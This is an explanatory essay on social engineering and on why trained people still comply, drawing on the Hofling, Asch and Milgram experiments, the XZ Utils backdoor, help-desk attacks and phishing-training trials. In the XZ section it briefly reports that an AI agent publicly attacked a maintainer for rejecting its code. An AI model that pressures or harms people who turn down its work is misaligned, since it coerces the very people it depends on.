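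Hospital rules barred nurses from taking drug orders by phone or giving unapproved drugs, and the dose ordered was twice the limit on the label. Even so, 21 of the 22 nurses went to give the drug before an observer stopped them. When Hofling and colleagues described the situation to 33 other nurses and student nurses, 31 said they would refuse. JoVE, a publisher of science videos, treats this gap between prediction and behavior as the main lesson of the study. But someone answering a hypothetical question has time to think and no doctor waiting on the line, and being asked is itself a hint that something is wrong with the order.

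Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* reports that about half of the nurses who complied had noticed that the dose was too high. More careful reading might have stopped the rest, but the nurses who noticed already knew enough to refuse. Hospital rules also gave them grounds to refuse, but a nurse who insisted on the rules would have had to argue with a doctor and delay a patient's treatment, and such orders were probably genuine nearly every time.

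In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson published a similar experiment, but the drug was Valium, which nurses knew well, and the nurses could talk to their colleagues first. Only 2 of 18 (11%) obeyed, according to Get Revising's *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a set of student revision notes.

Both samples were small, but a gap between 95% and 11% is far too large to be due to chance. Its cause is less clear, because Rank and Jacobson changed both the familiarity of the drug and whether nurses could consult colleagues. To separate these effects, researchers would need two more groups of nurses, one with a familiar drug and nobody to ask, and one with an unfamiliar drug and colleagues nearby. Eleven years had also passed between the studies, and nurses may have become more willing to question doctors.

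Either change could plausibly have a large effect. The Astroten label told nurses that the dose was excessive but not what it would do to the patient. A nurse who knows what too much Valium does can name the harm, and Simply Psychology argues that this gives her a stronger justification for defying a doctor. Colleagues make it more likely that someone spots the overdose. If three nurses each independently have an even chance of spotting it, the chance that they all miss it is one in eight. This helps only if whoever spots it speaks up, which is easier among equals than on the phone to a doctor.

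JoVE also describes a 1995 study by Krackow and Blass, in which nurses who refused inappropriate orders felt more personally responsible than those who carried them out. Feeling responsible may make people more likely to refuse. However, people who have obeyed a bad order also have a reason to hold the doctor responsible afterwards, so the study doesn't settle whether the nurses' sense of responsibility came before or after their decision.

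### The escape from Clinton prison

A nurse on the phone to Dr Smith was the only person between the order and the patient. Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in northern New York, had many people and hundreds of checks between its prisoners and the outside world, yet two convicted murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, escaped in June 2015. The state's Inspector General, Catherine Leahy Scott, published a 150-page report a year later. Her investigators did more than 175 interviews, including with Sweat, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Ten Years Later*.

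Joyce Mitchell, a civilian, supervised prisoners in the tailor shop, where she came to know the two men. WAMC's *Inspector General Releases Scathing Report On Prison Escape* (2016) recounts that she flirted with them and pursued relationships, openly ignoring her supervisors. Later she brought them contraband, including some of the tools they used, and became part of the escape plan. The prisoners also got help from a veteran officer, Gene Palmer.

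Mitchell knew who the men were and that her supervisors disapproved, and she could have asked any of those supervisors for help. But by the time the men wanted tools, reporting them would have meant explaining her own conduct, which probably made each refusal harder than the last. Her supervisors had seen enough to step in much earlier, when she had little to confess. They spoke to her, but left her in the job when she carried on.

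Staff at the front gate should have searched her bag, but they did not routinely search employees' belongings, according to WAMC's *IG Report Finds Multiple Failings In Clinton Correctional Prison Break* (2016). She could therefore carry things in without anyone having to charm or deceive the gate officers. The officers were checking colleagues they saw every day, much as Claude Code's users were checking commands that were nearly always harmless.

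Sweat spent 85 nights outside his cell working on the escape route, according to Lake Oconee Breeze's *On one-year anniversary of dramatic prison break*. Staff should have carried out more than 400 checks in that time, and the Inspector General concluded that a single proper one would have stopped the escape. If officers had done just one check in 100 properly, at random, Sweat's chance of getting past 400 of them would have been 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2%. Hundreds of independent mistakes are therefore a poor explanation. The officers had more likely stopped properly checking at all, so adding another hundred checks would have made little difference.

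Leahy Scott, quoted by WTSP, called the prisoners "particularly cunning and resourceful". They probably were, but they needed to win over only a few people because so many others were not looking. In March 2015 an officer recorded a search of Matt's cell, which measured roughly 48 square feet, and missed a hole about 18 inches by 14 in the rear wall. Anyone who looked at the wall would have found the hole, even without a course on manipulative prisoners.

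The state's corrections department suspended a dozen Clinton employees, including the superintendent, and began reforms. But in 2018, the Inspector General's surprise inspections of four state prisons found officers asleep on duty and unlocked basement doors, according to BTPM (2018). The inspections followed another improper relationship between a prisoner and a civilian worker at Clinton in 2017. The 2015 escape was so notorious that every officer must have known what skipped checks could lead to, but on an ordinary night, skipping a check still saved effort and had no visible consequence.

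### A caller who claimed to be the police

Between 1994 and 2004, a man phoned fast-food restaurants in the United States, pretended to be a police officer and persuaded managers to strip-search employees. He succeeded more than thirty times at McDonald's restaurants alone, according to the Kentucky Court of Appeals in *McDonald's Corporation v. Ogborn* (2009).

One of his calls reached Donna Summers, an assistant manager in Mount Washington, Kentucky, in April 2004. He said an employee had stolen a purse, and gave a description that Summers thought matched an 18-year-old colleague. On his instructions, Summers told the young woman she could be searched in the office or be arrested and searched at the police station. Both options treated the accusation as true, like the two admissions that a detective offers a suspect. The search went in small steps, and Summers removed the young woman's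 clothes and phone from the room.

Another assistant manager, Kim Dockery, arrived, gave the young woman an apron to cover herself and went back to running the restaurant. The caller then wanted a man to guard the young woman, so Summers fetched a cook, Jason Bradley. He talked to the caller for several minutes, told Summers that the situation was unacceptable and returned to work, but he did not call the police or a senior manager. The caller then had Summers send for her fiancé, who did not work there. He stayed for nearly two hours and, following the caller's instructions, sexually assaulted the young woman.

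After he left, Summers handed the phone to a maintenance worker, Tom Simms. Simms and several other employees soon concluded that the call was a fraud. Summers's supervisor came in and phoned the police, more than three hours after the call began.

Summers could see and hear that the young woman objected throughout. She had colleagues in the building, and she could have contacted a supervisor or phoned the police station. A manager in Leitchfield who was deceived by an earlier call had explained to police why she didn't phone them. She "thought it was local police who had called her", an officer recalled in a press report reproduced in *McDonalds strip search scam*. The caller had taken the place of the people a manager would normally ask. The swindlers who ran the support desk in the cryptocurrency fraud had done the same.

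The company's training also helped the caller, because it taught staff to cooperate with the police. McDonald's never told its staff about the hoax, although its lawyers had documented many of the calls. A jury awarded damages to the young woman and Summers, and the judges found evidence that the company had stayed silent to protect its image. Prosecutors charged a Florida security guard with making the call, but a jury acquitted him.

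Expert witnesses agreed that the hoaxes succeeded because people have a strong instinct to obey authority. This can't be the whole explanation, since Bradley and Simms heard the same caller and refused. They came in from outside and saw a frightened, naked colleague and a stranger on the phone all at once, whereas Summers had reached that point through a series of smaller decisions. To stop, she would also have had to admit that what she had already done was wrong, an admission Bradley and Simms didn't have to make.

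The judges accepted that a warning would probably have stopped the hoaxes from working again. A case in Davenport, Iowa, makes this less certain. In January 2003 an assistant manager at an Applebee's restaurant searched a waitress for 90 minutes on the orders of a caller who claimed to be a regional manager. According to the same collection of press reports, the assistant manager had recently read a company memo about hoax calls. One failure does not show that such memos are useless, because nobody counted the managers who read one and hung up on a hoax caller.

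### A volunteer who accepted help

Lasse Collin maintained XZ Utils, a free file-compression program included in many versions of the Linux operating system. He did the work unpaid, in his own time, and for years he was its only maintainer. The people who pressured him complained that he was too slow, and he largely agreed with them. None of them impersonated an authority.

In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless improvement, and more followed. The next April, an account named Jigar Kumar began to complain that Collin was neglecting Jia Tan's work, although he had already accepted four of the contributions. An account named Dennis Ens joined in a month later. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reproduces seven emails that the two accounts sent in about two months. Collin apologised for being slow. In June he explained that he had long-term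 mental health problems and reminded them that this was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens replied that he was sorry to hear it, "but the community desires more", and suggested handing over part of the work.

By the end of June, Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". By December Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published a release. Almost a year later, Jia Tan hid a backdoor in the program, which would have let an attacker run commands on a great many computers. Andres Freund, a developer from outside the project, found it in March 2024, before most of those computers had installed the new version. The people who had pressed Collin used email addresses that mostly appear nowhere else on the internet, and they were probably working with Jia Tan.

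Collin knew that he needed help and that Jia Tan's work was good. He could judge code well, but he could infer little from good code about the person who wrote it. A patient attacker has as much reason to send useful improvements as an honest volunteer, just as a fraudulent platform will pay out a small first withdrawal like an honest one. He also couldn't get an independent opinion from his mailing list, because the two people demanding change there were apparently part of the deception.

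The project had no rule for choosing a new maintainer, as is normal for small volunteer projects, so there was no rule to fail. Collin gradually gave the right to approve changes to Jia Tan, who seemed to have earned it, and was not asked for one dangerous approval that he could have refused. Refusing to share that right would have meant doing all the work alone, with complaints arriving every week or two.

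Paying maintainers might not solve the problem. In *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, Corbet (2024) agrees that Collin's position made him vulnerable but points out that well-paid, relaxed maintainers also welcome help from strangers. Free software depends on that help, and trusting the strangers who offer it has nearly always turned out to be justified. More money might have given Collin time to look into his new colleague, but it's not clear what he would have found.

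Collin never gave Jia Tan access to the project's main website or to the copy of the code he hosted there, according to Tukaani's *xz backdoor*, his own page about the incident. This did not prevent the backdoor, but it gave him a place from which to rebuild. Other maintainers now also face pressure from software, as Scott Shambaugh did when an AI agent publicly attacked him for rejecting its code.

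### A check that an impostor can pass

Company help desks reset passwords for employees who are locked out of their accounts. Help desk staff are gatekeepers, though their employers hire them mostly to let people in. In April 2025 criminals used this route to attack the Co-op, a British retailer. In the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the Co-op's technology chief, Rob Elsey, told MPs that the criminals had impersonated a colleague and "successfully answer[ed] a number of security questions". They got the reset and began to misuse the account about an hour later.

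From this description, whoever handled the request followed the procedure, knowing only that the caller had given the right answers. These questions test whether a caller has certain information, so a thief who has obtained it passes as easily as its owner. Ringing the employee back on a number already on file would be a harder test. Automated defences spotted the misuse within minutes and the Co-op stopped the criminals from locking up its systems, but they had already copied its members' contact details.

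In a US lawsuit over an earlier attack, the cleaning-products maker Clorox alleges that Cognizant, which ran its help desk, gave a hacker a password without checking his identity. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) quotes an alleged transcript in which a caller says he has no password and the agent replies, "So let me provide the password to you". Cognizant says Clorox hired it for a narrow set of tasks, which it performed reasonably. If the transcript is accurate, a simple identity check might have stopped the attacker, though the Co-op's attacker got through one.

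Marks & Spencer, another British retailer, suffered a similar attack the same month and expected it to cost £300 million in profit. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that 50,000 people worked on its systems and that an attacker had "only to be lucky once". If each of those people refused an impostor 99.99% of the time, an attacker who could try them all would still have a more than 99% chance of getting past at least one. No realistic amount of training would lower that chance much. In practice attackers approach only a few people, but they can choose whom to call and try again after a refusal.

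Help desk staff also have good reasons not to be too suspicious. If a desk handles 20,000 reset requests a year, ten of them from impostors, and wrongly turns away 1% of the honest callers, about 200 colleagues lose working time, and some will complain. Given what an attack can cost, the company should accept that. But the agent has to deal with the complaints, usually while more callers wait, and never learns which refusals stopped an attack.

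People who work in security can fall for such calls too. *ShinyHunters taunts ReliaQuest after its own employee falls for social engineering attack* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity firm ReliaQuest confirmed in August 2026 that an employee had handed over a password, though it disputes the hackers' claims about how far they got. Impostors are also getting better information. *Russian spies turn one cloud breach into a stepping stone* (Markovic, 2026) describes spies who steal staff directories from one organisation and use them to impersonate its employees to the next.

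### Refusals that leave no record

Companies sometimes don't report even successful attacks. Norman said he had reason to believe that two other large British companies had suffered major attacks in the previous four months without reporting them, according to Claims Journal's *UK Companies Should Have to Disclose Major Cyberattacks, M&S Says* (2025). Such companies are unlikely to publish how many calls their staff turned down.

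Bradley's refusal is on record only because the hoax continued without him and ended in court. If Summers had listened to him and hung up, the young woman would still have had a complaint, but there might never have been a four-week trial with sworn testimony about what a cook said in the manager's office. Other maintainers may have turned away a helpful stranger who had the same plan as Jia Tan. They would have no way of knowing, and might even feel a little guilty for being unfriendly.

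Researchers counted refusals in the two nurse experiments, as they do in trials where they send fake phishing emails to hospital staff. Employers could collect similar figures on real attempts by asking staff to report the requests they refuse. At present, many employers have little reason to ask. If Ruth hangs up on the man who wants a supplier paid by four o'clock, her firm's accounts look the same as on any other day. He can then ring her colleague at the next desk, who doesn't know he has already tried.

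## Do training and warnings protect people?

Researchers can test training and warnings by counting refusals, and the better trials also choose at random who gets the training. If fewer trained people are then fooled, the training is probably the reason. Some of these trials found clear benefits and others found almost none, but they tested very different things, from a phone call about one particular scam to a mandatory yearly course for employees.

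### How a warning is supposed to work

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed that a warning makes people resistant by giving them time to think of counterarguments before the appeal comes. Some evidence supports this. Warnings stop working when experimenters distract people between the warning and the message, according to Daiku, Kugihara and colleagues (2020), in *Effective forewarning requires central route processing*. Another explanation, called reactance, is that people resist pressure to protect their freedom to decide. This could work even for someone who knows nothing about the subject, since they only need to know that somebody intends to persuade them.

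Wood and Quinn pooled experiments with short delays and found that warned people resisted the appeal more than unwarned people. How much people cared about the topic also made a difference. But in most such experiments, participants knew a message was about to arrive, whereas Ruth has to remember her fraud course while the caller is talking.

Daiku and colleagues tested whether people manage this by inventing a "black background effect". They wrote that white letters on a black background make people gullible and that some con artists exploit this. About half of the 162 participants read this warning in what seemed to be an unrelated questionnaire. Everyone then saw an advertisement for bottled water in white letters on black. Some read it carefully, while others did arithmetic at the same time. Careful readers who had been warned rated the advertisement as more manipulative than those who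 had not (5.0 versus 4.2 on a seven-point scale). Among distracted readers, the warning made almost no difference (4.5 versus 4.4). Nearly all the warned participants could pick the effect out of a list afterwards, so they had not forgotten it, but the distracted ones thought of it less while reading.

Hearing that one's savings are in danger is much more distracting than doing arithmetic. In a Japanese police survey that Daiku and colleagues cite, 67.4% of fraud victims said the possibility of a scam had not occurred to them at the time, although 70.7% had known about the scammers' methods. Because the second figure covers only victims, it can't show whether knowing the methods protects people. If 90% of the people who resisted the same scams also knew the methods, for example, the odds of being deceived would have been almost three-quarters lower among people who knew them than among those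 who didn't.

People may also ignore a warning because they think it is meant for somebody else. In a survey of 2,000 adults, 83% thought other people were more likely to be scammed than they were, according to *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024), by the Scams Against Older Adults Advisory Group of the FTC, the main US consumer protection agency. Most of them could be right, if a few people suffer most of the frauds. But people who feel this safe are less likely to look for advice, and simply telling them they are at risk does not reliably change their minds.

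Training may work better when people are first shown that they can be fooled. In experiments published in 2002, the psychologist Brad Sagarin and colleagues taught students to recognise advertisements that misuse authority, such as one in which an actor poses as an expert. The lesson protected students better when the researchers first showed them that they had just fallen for such an advertisement. Many employers now apply a similar idea by sending staff fake scam emails and teaching those who click.

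### Warnings that helped

In an experiment that Susanne Scheibe and colleagues published in 2014, volunteers at an AARP call centre phoned people who had already lost money to telemarketing fraud. They warned some about one type of scam and others about a different type. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant rang with a false offer of help in applying for a federal grant, for a fee of $279. The Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* describes the results. The experiment involved 895 people, including a control group whom the volunteers had asked about television, according to *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024).

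Both warnings made people less likely to accept the offer without hesitation. A warning about the same scam led more people to refuse outright, while a warning about the other scam led more people to accept sceptically. However, the warning about the same scam worked only at two weeks, while the other still had an effect at four. Perhaps people who had heard about a different scam had to work out a general lesson, which they then remembered for longer. The difference could also be chance, since three groups and two delays leave only about 150 people in each combination. The caller asked people only to accept a package containing information and an invoice, and nobody in the experiment paid anything.

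Short lessons can also help people who have not been victims. Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, gave some of 1,976 American adults a three-minute video or a text about tactics such as promising enormous returns or claiming that an offer will soon end. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 10, how likely they would be to invest in several offers. For fraudulent offers, the average was 5.4 without a lesson, 3.2 after the video and 3.0 after the text, a reduction of about 40%.

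Six months later, this benefit had almost entirely gone. People who had seen one lesson rated the fraudulent offers 5.6 or 5.7, compared with 5.8 for those who had seen none. Burke and colleagues had also sent half of the trained participants a second lesson after three months, and this group's average was 5.2. The difference is real but small, and it may be due to seeing two lessons or to seeing one more recently. The second lesson did little for the third of participants with the lowest financial literacy. In every group, people were still more willing to invest in the fraudulent offers than in the genuine ones.

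*Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention* (Langton, Preble and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial with the US Postal Inspection Service that measured what people did with their own money. Inspectors can intercept envelopes sent to addresses that mail scammers use, and the return addresses show who is paying. The researchers randomly divided 2,253 households that had sent payments into three groups. One group received nothing. Another received a letter explaining that they had paid a scammer and how to recognise other scams. The third received the letter, a brochure inviting them to become "fraud fighters", and several more mailings two weeks apart.

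Over the next four months, inspectors intercepted new payments from 28.6% of the households that received nothing, 26.2% of those that received one letter and 23.5% of those that received repeated mailings (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026, *Calling All Fraud Fighters!*). The difference between the first and last groups was five points and statistically significant (p = 0.029), so the repeated mailings stopped about one household in 20 from paying again. Langton and DeLiema (2025, *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign*) put the relative reduction at 22%, but the full report's figures give about 18%.

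The mailings seem to have had little effect on the households that paid most often. Among long-term victims, the share who paid just once during the four months fell from 17.7% to 11.7%, but about 2% paid six or more times with or without the mailings. The last mailing went out only about two and a half months before monitoring stopped, so nobody knows whether the benefit lasted.

In September 2020, the Danish bank Spar Nord tried a less personal warning. It sent a message through its online banking site to customers over 40 about callers who pretend to be from the bank, the tax authorities or the police. Jensen and colleagues compared customers over and under 40 before and after the message and found no sign that it reduced fraud, even though most of the frauds in their data took place by phone. They do not know how many customers read it. An expert at the bank also thought it odd for a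 bank to tell people not to trust callers who say they are from a bank.

### Nearly 20,000 hospital employees

Phishing emails imitate ordinary messages to get people to give up a password or install harmful software. In 2023, UC San Diego Health, a Californian medical centre, tested its phishing training on 19,789 employees. Each received one fake phishing email a month for eight months, drawn from a set of ten. Ho, Mirian and colleagues describe the trial in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. The hospital divided employees at random into five groups. In four of them, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page, either plain text or an interactive exercise. Those who clicked in the fifth group, the control, saw an error message that did not mention phishing.

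All employees also had to take a yearly online security course, which dealt largely with this kind of deception. Those who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had not taken it for more than a year, so there was no sign that the course helped. The hospital did not randomly assign when employees took the course, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But people who put off a compulsory course are probably a little more careless than average, which should have made the course look more effective than it was.

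The pages that employees saw after clicking did slightly better. On average, the failure rate in the trained groups was 1.7 percentage points lower than in the control group. With so many employees, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. If 1,000 employees each received a phishing email, the training would prevent about 17 clicks, and about 120 employees would still click.

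The choice of email mattered far more. 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, compared with 30.8% for one about a change to vacation policy. If a hospital with no control group sent the vacation message in January and the password message in June, its failure rate would fall by 94%, and the hospital would probably credit the training.

By the eighth month, 56% of employees had clicked a phishing link at least once, including hundreds who had ignored the first seven emails. Employees who thought they would never fall for phishing were probably wrong.

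The method also reached few people at a time, because it trained only the employees who clicked, about 10% in a typical test. Those employees rarely paid much attention to the training page. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them.

Some of the small benefit may come from learning that the employer sends tests, which the error message did not reveal to the control group. Ho and colleagues describe another trial, by Daniele Lain and colleagues, in which trained employees did no better than those who received only an email warning of consequences if they failed again. In an earlier 15-month trial of 14,000 employees by Lain's team, those who received training clicked more often than those who did not.

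### Who finishes the training?

In the hospital trial, employees who completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on later emails than those who received one but did not finish it. Employees chose whether to finish, so the difference may reflect who finishes exercises rather than what the exercise taught. Suppose the exercise taught nothing, but conscientious people finish exercises and click on 8% of phishing emails, while everyone else leaves them unfinished and clicks on 10%. Those who finished would still be 20% less likely to click.

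Ho and colleagues argue that this is probably not the whole explanation. If finishing were only a sign of a careful person, employees who finished the plain text pages should also have clicked less later, but they did not. The argument is reasonable, but the exercise took more effort to finish. It required an answer to every question, whereas an employee could finish a text page by scrolling down and pressing a button. Finishing the exercise may therefore be a stronger sign of a careful person.

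Comparing whole groups is a fairer test, since the hospital assigned those at random. Averaged over the ten emails, failure rates were 11.9% and 12.1% in the two groups with interactive exercises, and 12.0% and 12.2% in the two with text pages. So few people finished the exercises that a real benefit to those who did might not show in these averages. But an employer who paid extra for the interactive version would have seen almost no difference.

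Similar problems affect the records many employers already keep. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied 19,341 university employees over 17 tests. Employees who had clicked in one test clicked in the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. This gap overstates any harm done by the training page that clickers saw. After accounting for lasting differences between employees and for their earlier behaviour, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking once and seeing the page raised the chance of clicking again by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Most repeat clicking therefore reflects differences between employees, some of whom may have demanding jobs or know little about computers.

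Even this estimate cannot separate the effect of the page from that of the click, because everyone who clicked saw a page. The design of the page did seem to matter, since clicking did little to raise the risk of another click when the page discussed the emotions the email had exploited and explained how to report such messages. But employees who engaged with the page were more likely to click again than those who dismissed it. Hydari and colleagues suggest that a mistake without consequences may embolden people. The result for engagement is roughly the opposite of what the hospital found for interactive exercises, which is another reason to be cautious about comparing people by how they respond to training.

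### Why the trials disagree

Inattention to the training cannot explain every disappointing result. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) randomly assigned employees at an American financial technology firm to videos with a quiz, the same videos followed by interactive exercises, or no training until after the study. Those assigned to training had to complete it before the test emails arrived. Each of the 12,511 employees in the final data then received one fake phishing email within three months. The training had no significant effect on how many people clicked or how many reported the email.

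Rozema and Davis call their study a reproduction rather than a replication because they tested the same idea with different training in a different kind of company. Most employees needed the training that year for legal reasons, so the control group was small. The study could have missed a benefit as small as the hospital's 1.7 points, but it probably would have detected a large one.

They also rated each email's difficulty on a scale from NIST, the US standards agency, based on how many visible clues the email contained and how well it fit the recipient's work. Employees clicked on 7% of easy emails and 15% of hard ones. In the hospital, training helped most clearly with an easy email about a login problem, which 3.4% of the control group and about 1.1% of the trained groups clicked. Training made almost no difference on the vacation email. It also did not help with the password email, even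 though that one was as easy as the login email. Still, it is plausible that lessons about suspicious links and odd addresses help least when an email looks like ordinary work.

Protection also depends on what the warning covers. Scheibe's volunteers described a scam that some people then encountered, whereas the hospital's training page explained an email the employee had already received, and the next month's email was usually different. Training can also prepare people for the wrong kind of influence. The navy trainees' classes on open pressure did not protect them from mild but misleading questions, much as viewers who know about the gorilla can still miss the changing curtain.

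The benefits also fade. Ho and colleagues cite research in which the effect of security training on quiz scores disappeared after four or five months, and another study in which it disappeared after one month. Fading helps explain why Burke and colleagues found a large effect immediately but almost none after six months without a reminder. It explains less about the hospital's yearly course, which showed no benefit even in the first month.

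A more likely reason is that the situations differ. Burke's participants judged investments right after watching a lesson on fraud, and they had nothing else to do. A nurse reading email between patients is closer to Daiku's distracted readers. Warnings at the moment of decision do not reliably solve this problem. In one experiment, a friendly researcher in a shopping area asked people to fill in a questionnaire. Some people's questionnaires had a warning at the top of each page never to share personal or bank information, but these people were not significantly less likely than the others to give their bank account number, according to the FTC's Scams Against Older Adults Advisory Group.

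Finally, the trials measured different kinds of failure. People lose money by posting a cheque to a scammer, but not by rating an investment. Clicking a link is somewhere in between, and some people click out of curiosity. In the university tests, 12.5% of emails led to a click, but when an email led to a page asking for a password, 3% of recipients entered one. Training might prevent some of these more serious mistakes without reducing clicks much, but the hospital and the financial firm mainly measured clicks.

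### Practice, and suspicion of honest messages

In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people could build resistance to persuasion much as they build resistance to disease through vaccination. His inoculation theory adds practice to an ordinary warning. People first learn to answer a weakened version of an argument, which should help them cope better with the full version later.

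In *Assessing Vulnerability to Social Security Scams*, Robb and Wendel (2021) tested whether training helps people spot scammers who impersonate the US agency that pays state pensions. Trainees judged six messages, half of them genuine, and after each one learned the answer and which clues to look for. Days later, 712 people from the trained and comparison groups judged 12 new messages. Trained people got 8.9 right on average, compared with 8.1 for people who had read about something else. Neither reading the same tips without practice nor reading the agency's own warnings helped significantly.

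This lesson made people better at telling fake messages from genuine ones, not just more suspicious. The share of fake messages they accepted as genuine fell from 32% to 26%, and the share of genuine messages they rejected as fake fell from 33% to 25%. Their d′, a measure of how well people distinguish the two regardless of their general distrust, rose from about 0.9 to 1.3. The practice also helped with emails that claimed to come from Amazon or the Red Cross, but not with text messages, perhaps because participants had learned to inspect email addresses and links. The benefit was smaller after ten days than after three, and in a second experiment it was no longer statistically significant at four weeks.

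Other lessons have increased suspicion without improving judgement. *Spot the Scam* (2026) reports that younger and older adults were more inclined to label emails as scams after a lesson, but were no better at telling scams from genuine emails. Burke and colleagues' lessons increased suspicion and improved judgement, both to some extent. Immediately afterwards, interest in a genuine investment fell from 5.1 to 4.8 or 4.5, a much smaller drop than for the fraudulent ones. Six months later, the lessons had no effect on interest in genuine offers.

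General suspicion may be worthwhile for someone who can ignore most emails with little harm. It does more harm in a payments office or at a help desk, where nearly all requests are honest.

Researchers have also used inoculation against misinformation, often under the name "prebunking". Robb and Wendel cite successful uses against fake news and extremist recruitment. Here too, rejecting false stories doesn't by itself show better judgment, since someone who rejects every news story will also reject the false ones. Warnings that repeat a false claim may also backfire. The FTC's advisory group describes a study in which older adults who had heard false claims repeatedly came to remember them as true. The group therefore suggests telling people that the government will never ask for payment in gift cards, instead of repeating scammers' claims about gift cards.

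People who suspect fraud do not always refuse at once. heise online's *Digital payment transactions* reports a German survey in which people considered two genuine and two fraudulent payment requests. In the fraudulent cases, 57% suspected fraud, but only 24% said they would immediately reject the request. Some of the others may have wanted to check first, which is often sensible. But people can also fail to act on their suspicions. In Project Alpha, the researchers had a written list of precautions but relaxed them when the supposed psychics complained.

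Practising a refusal may help. In a trial that AARP published in 2003, people who had made their own plan for getting off the phone responded less to a later fraudulent sales call. Asking people to imagine the caller as a man in a ski mask at their door, demanding money, did not help.

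## Which conditions make trained and forewarned people comply?

Nine conditions recur in these frauds, seminars, interrogations and workplaces. One is having no practised way to refuse. Another is isolation from outside advice, when the gatekeeper has no independent person to ask or feels unable to ask one. Gatekeepers may also depend on the influencer for information, so that most of what they know about a request comes from whoever is making it. Graded commitment leads them from small agreements to a large one, and time pressure or fatigue leaves them too little time or energy to check. The influencer may also claim authority or expertise, real or false, that the gatekeeper would normally obey or believe.

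Trained and forewarned gatekeepers are more likely to comply when they like the influencer, feel in their debt, or have been led to see the act as minor, safe or justified. Interrogators use minimization to make confessing seem this way. Gatekeepers are also more vulnerable when they are confident that they would notice or resist a trick. Refusing is harder when it would bring a quarrel, a delay or an embarrassing admission, and when they have never practised it.

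Real cases usually combine several of these conditions. Donna Summers, who searched a colleague on a hoax caller's orders, faced at least four at once, so we can't tell from her case which mattered most. Experimenters can test the effect of one condition by changing it and keeping the rest the same, but their volunteers are seldom trained or forewarned.

### An ally in the group

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked groups of students to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one person in each group worked for him, and in some rounds those working for him all gave the same wrong answer. The real participant, who answered near the end, was wrong in 36.8% of those rounds, according to *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023). In that paper's own version, with 202 students in Switzerland, the error rate was 33%. An earlier meta-analysis of 44 close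 replications found an average of 25%.

Asch also found that participants made only about a quarter as many errors when one other person gave the right answers. In another variation, the dissenter's answers were even further from the truth than the majority's, and the error rate still fell to 9%. A dissenter can therefore help just by showing that disagreement is possible, so colleagues can help even if they know no more than the person under pressure.

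Most of these participants could see the correct answer, so many of them were probably complying rather than believing. Franzen and Mader paid some students one Swiss franc for each correct answer, and errors fell from 33% to 25%. An earlier experiment they describe offered $20 to the most accurate participants. The offer roughly halved conformity, to 15%, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. That experiment had only 90 participants, and other studies of payment have had conflicting results. Still, it makes sense that someone who badly wants to be right would rely more on others when she can't see the answer herself. Ruth might check an invoice more carefully if her bonus depended on it, but if only the caller can explain the invoice, caring more might lead her to ask him more questions.

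The Swiss students also answered political questions. When the rest of the group said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when the group said the opposite. Over five questions, the gap averaged 38 percentage points. Franzen and Mader compare this with the error rate for lines, but it is the difference between two groups pushed in opposite directions. Nobody answered alone, so the effect of the pressure on any one student's answer is unknown and probably smaller.

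### Milgram's variations

Between August 1961 and May 1962, Stanley Milgram told volunteers that they were helping with research on punishment and learning. An experimenter instructed each volunteer to give a "learner" in the next room an electric shock for every mistake, using 30 switches that went up to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, and the learner was an actor who cried out through the wall. In this baseline version, 25 of 40 people (62.5%) continued to 450 volts.

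Textbooks usually report this version and a few others. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of Milgram's experiment and checked the counts against his handwritten records. Overall, 43.6% of the 740 participants reached 450 volts, so most stopped earlier.

The share of people who reached the end varied widely with the arrangements. In two versions the experimenter explained the task and then left, and 9 of 40 people reached the end in one and 15 of 40 in the other. Only 4 of 40 did when two fellow volunteers (also actors) refused to continue, and 4 of 20 did when two experimenters gave opposite orders. But 37 of 40 stayed to the end when their job was to read out the questions while somebody else pressed the switches.

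Orders mattered more than prestige in Milgram's experiment. When participants could choose the shock level themselves, 1 of 40 reached the maximum. Moving the experiment from Yale to a dingy office in Bridgeport made no clear difference. In Bridgeport, 19 of 40 reached the maximum, compared with 26 and 20 in two Yale runs of the comparable version, which used different actors. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance or to the acting.

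Four of the versions also give a rough idea of how authority and group pressure combine. With neither orders nor peer pressure, 1 of 40 people reached the end. With peers pushing for stronger shocks but no orders, 7 did. With orders alone, 25 did, and with both, 29 did. Peer pressure added 15 percentage points without orders and 10 with them, so there is no sign that the two strengthened each other. However, in the version with peers but no orders, the lowest of the group's three suggestions set the shock, so each participant could keep it low without anyone's agreement.

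The effect of distance does not carry over directly to workplaces. Nearly all of the nurses in Hofling's experiment went to carry out a stranger's telephone order, but unlike Milgram's participants, they could not hear anyone screaming in the next room.

### Which of Milgram's conclusions survive?

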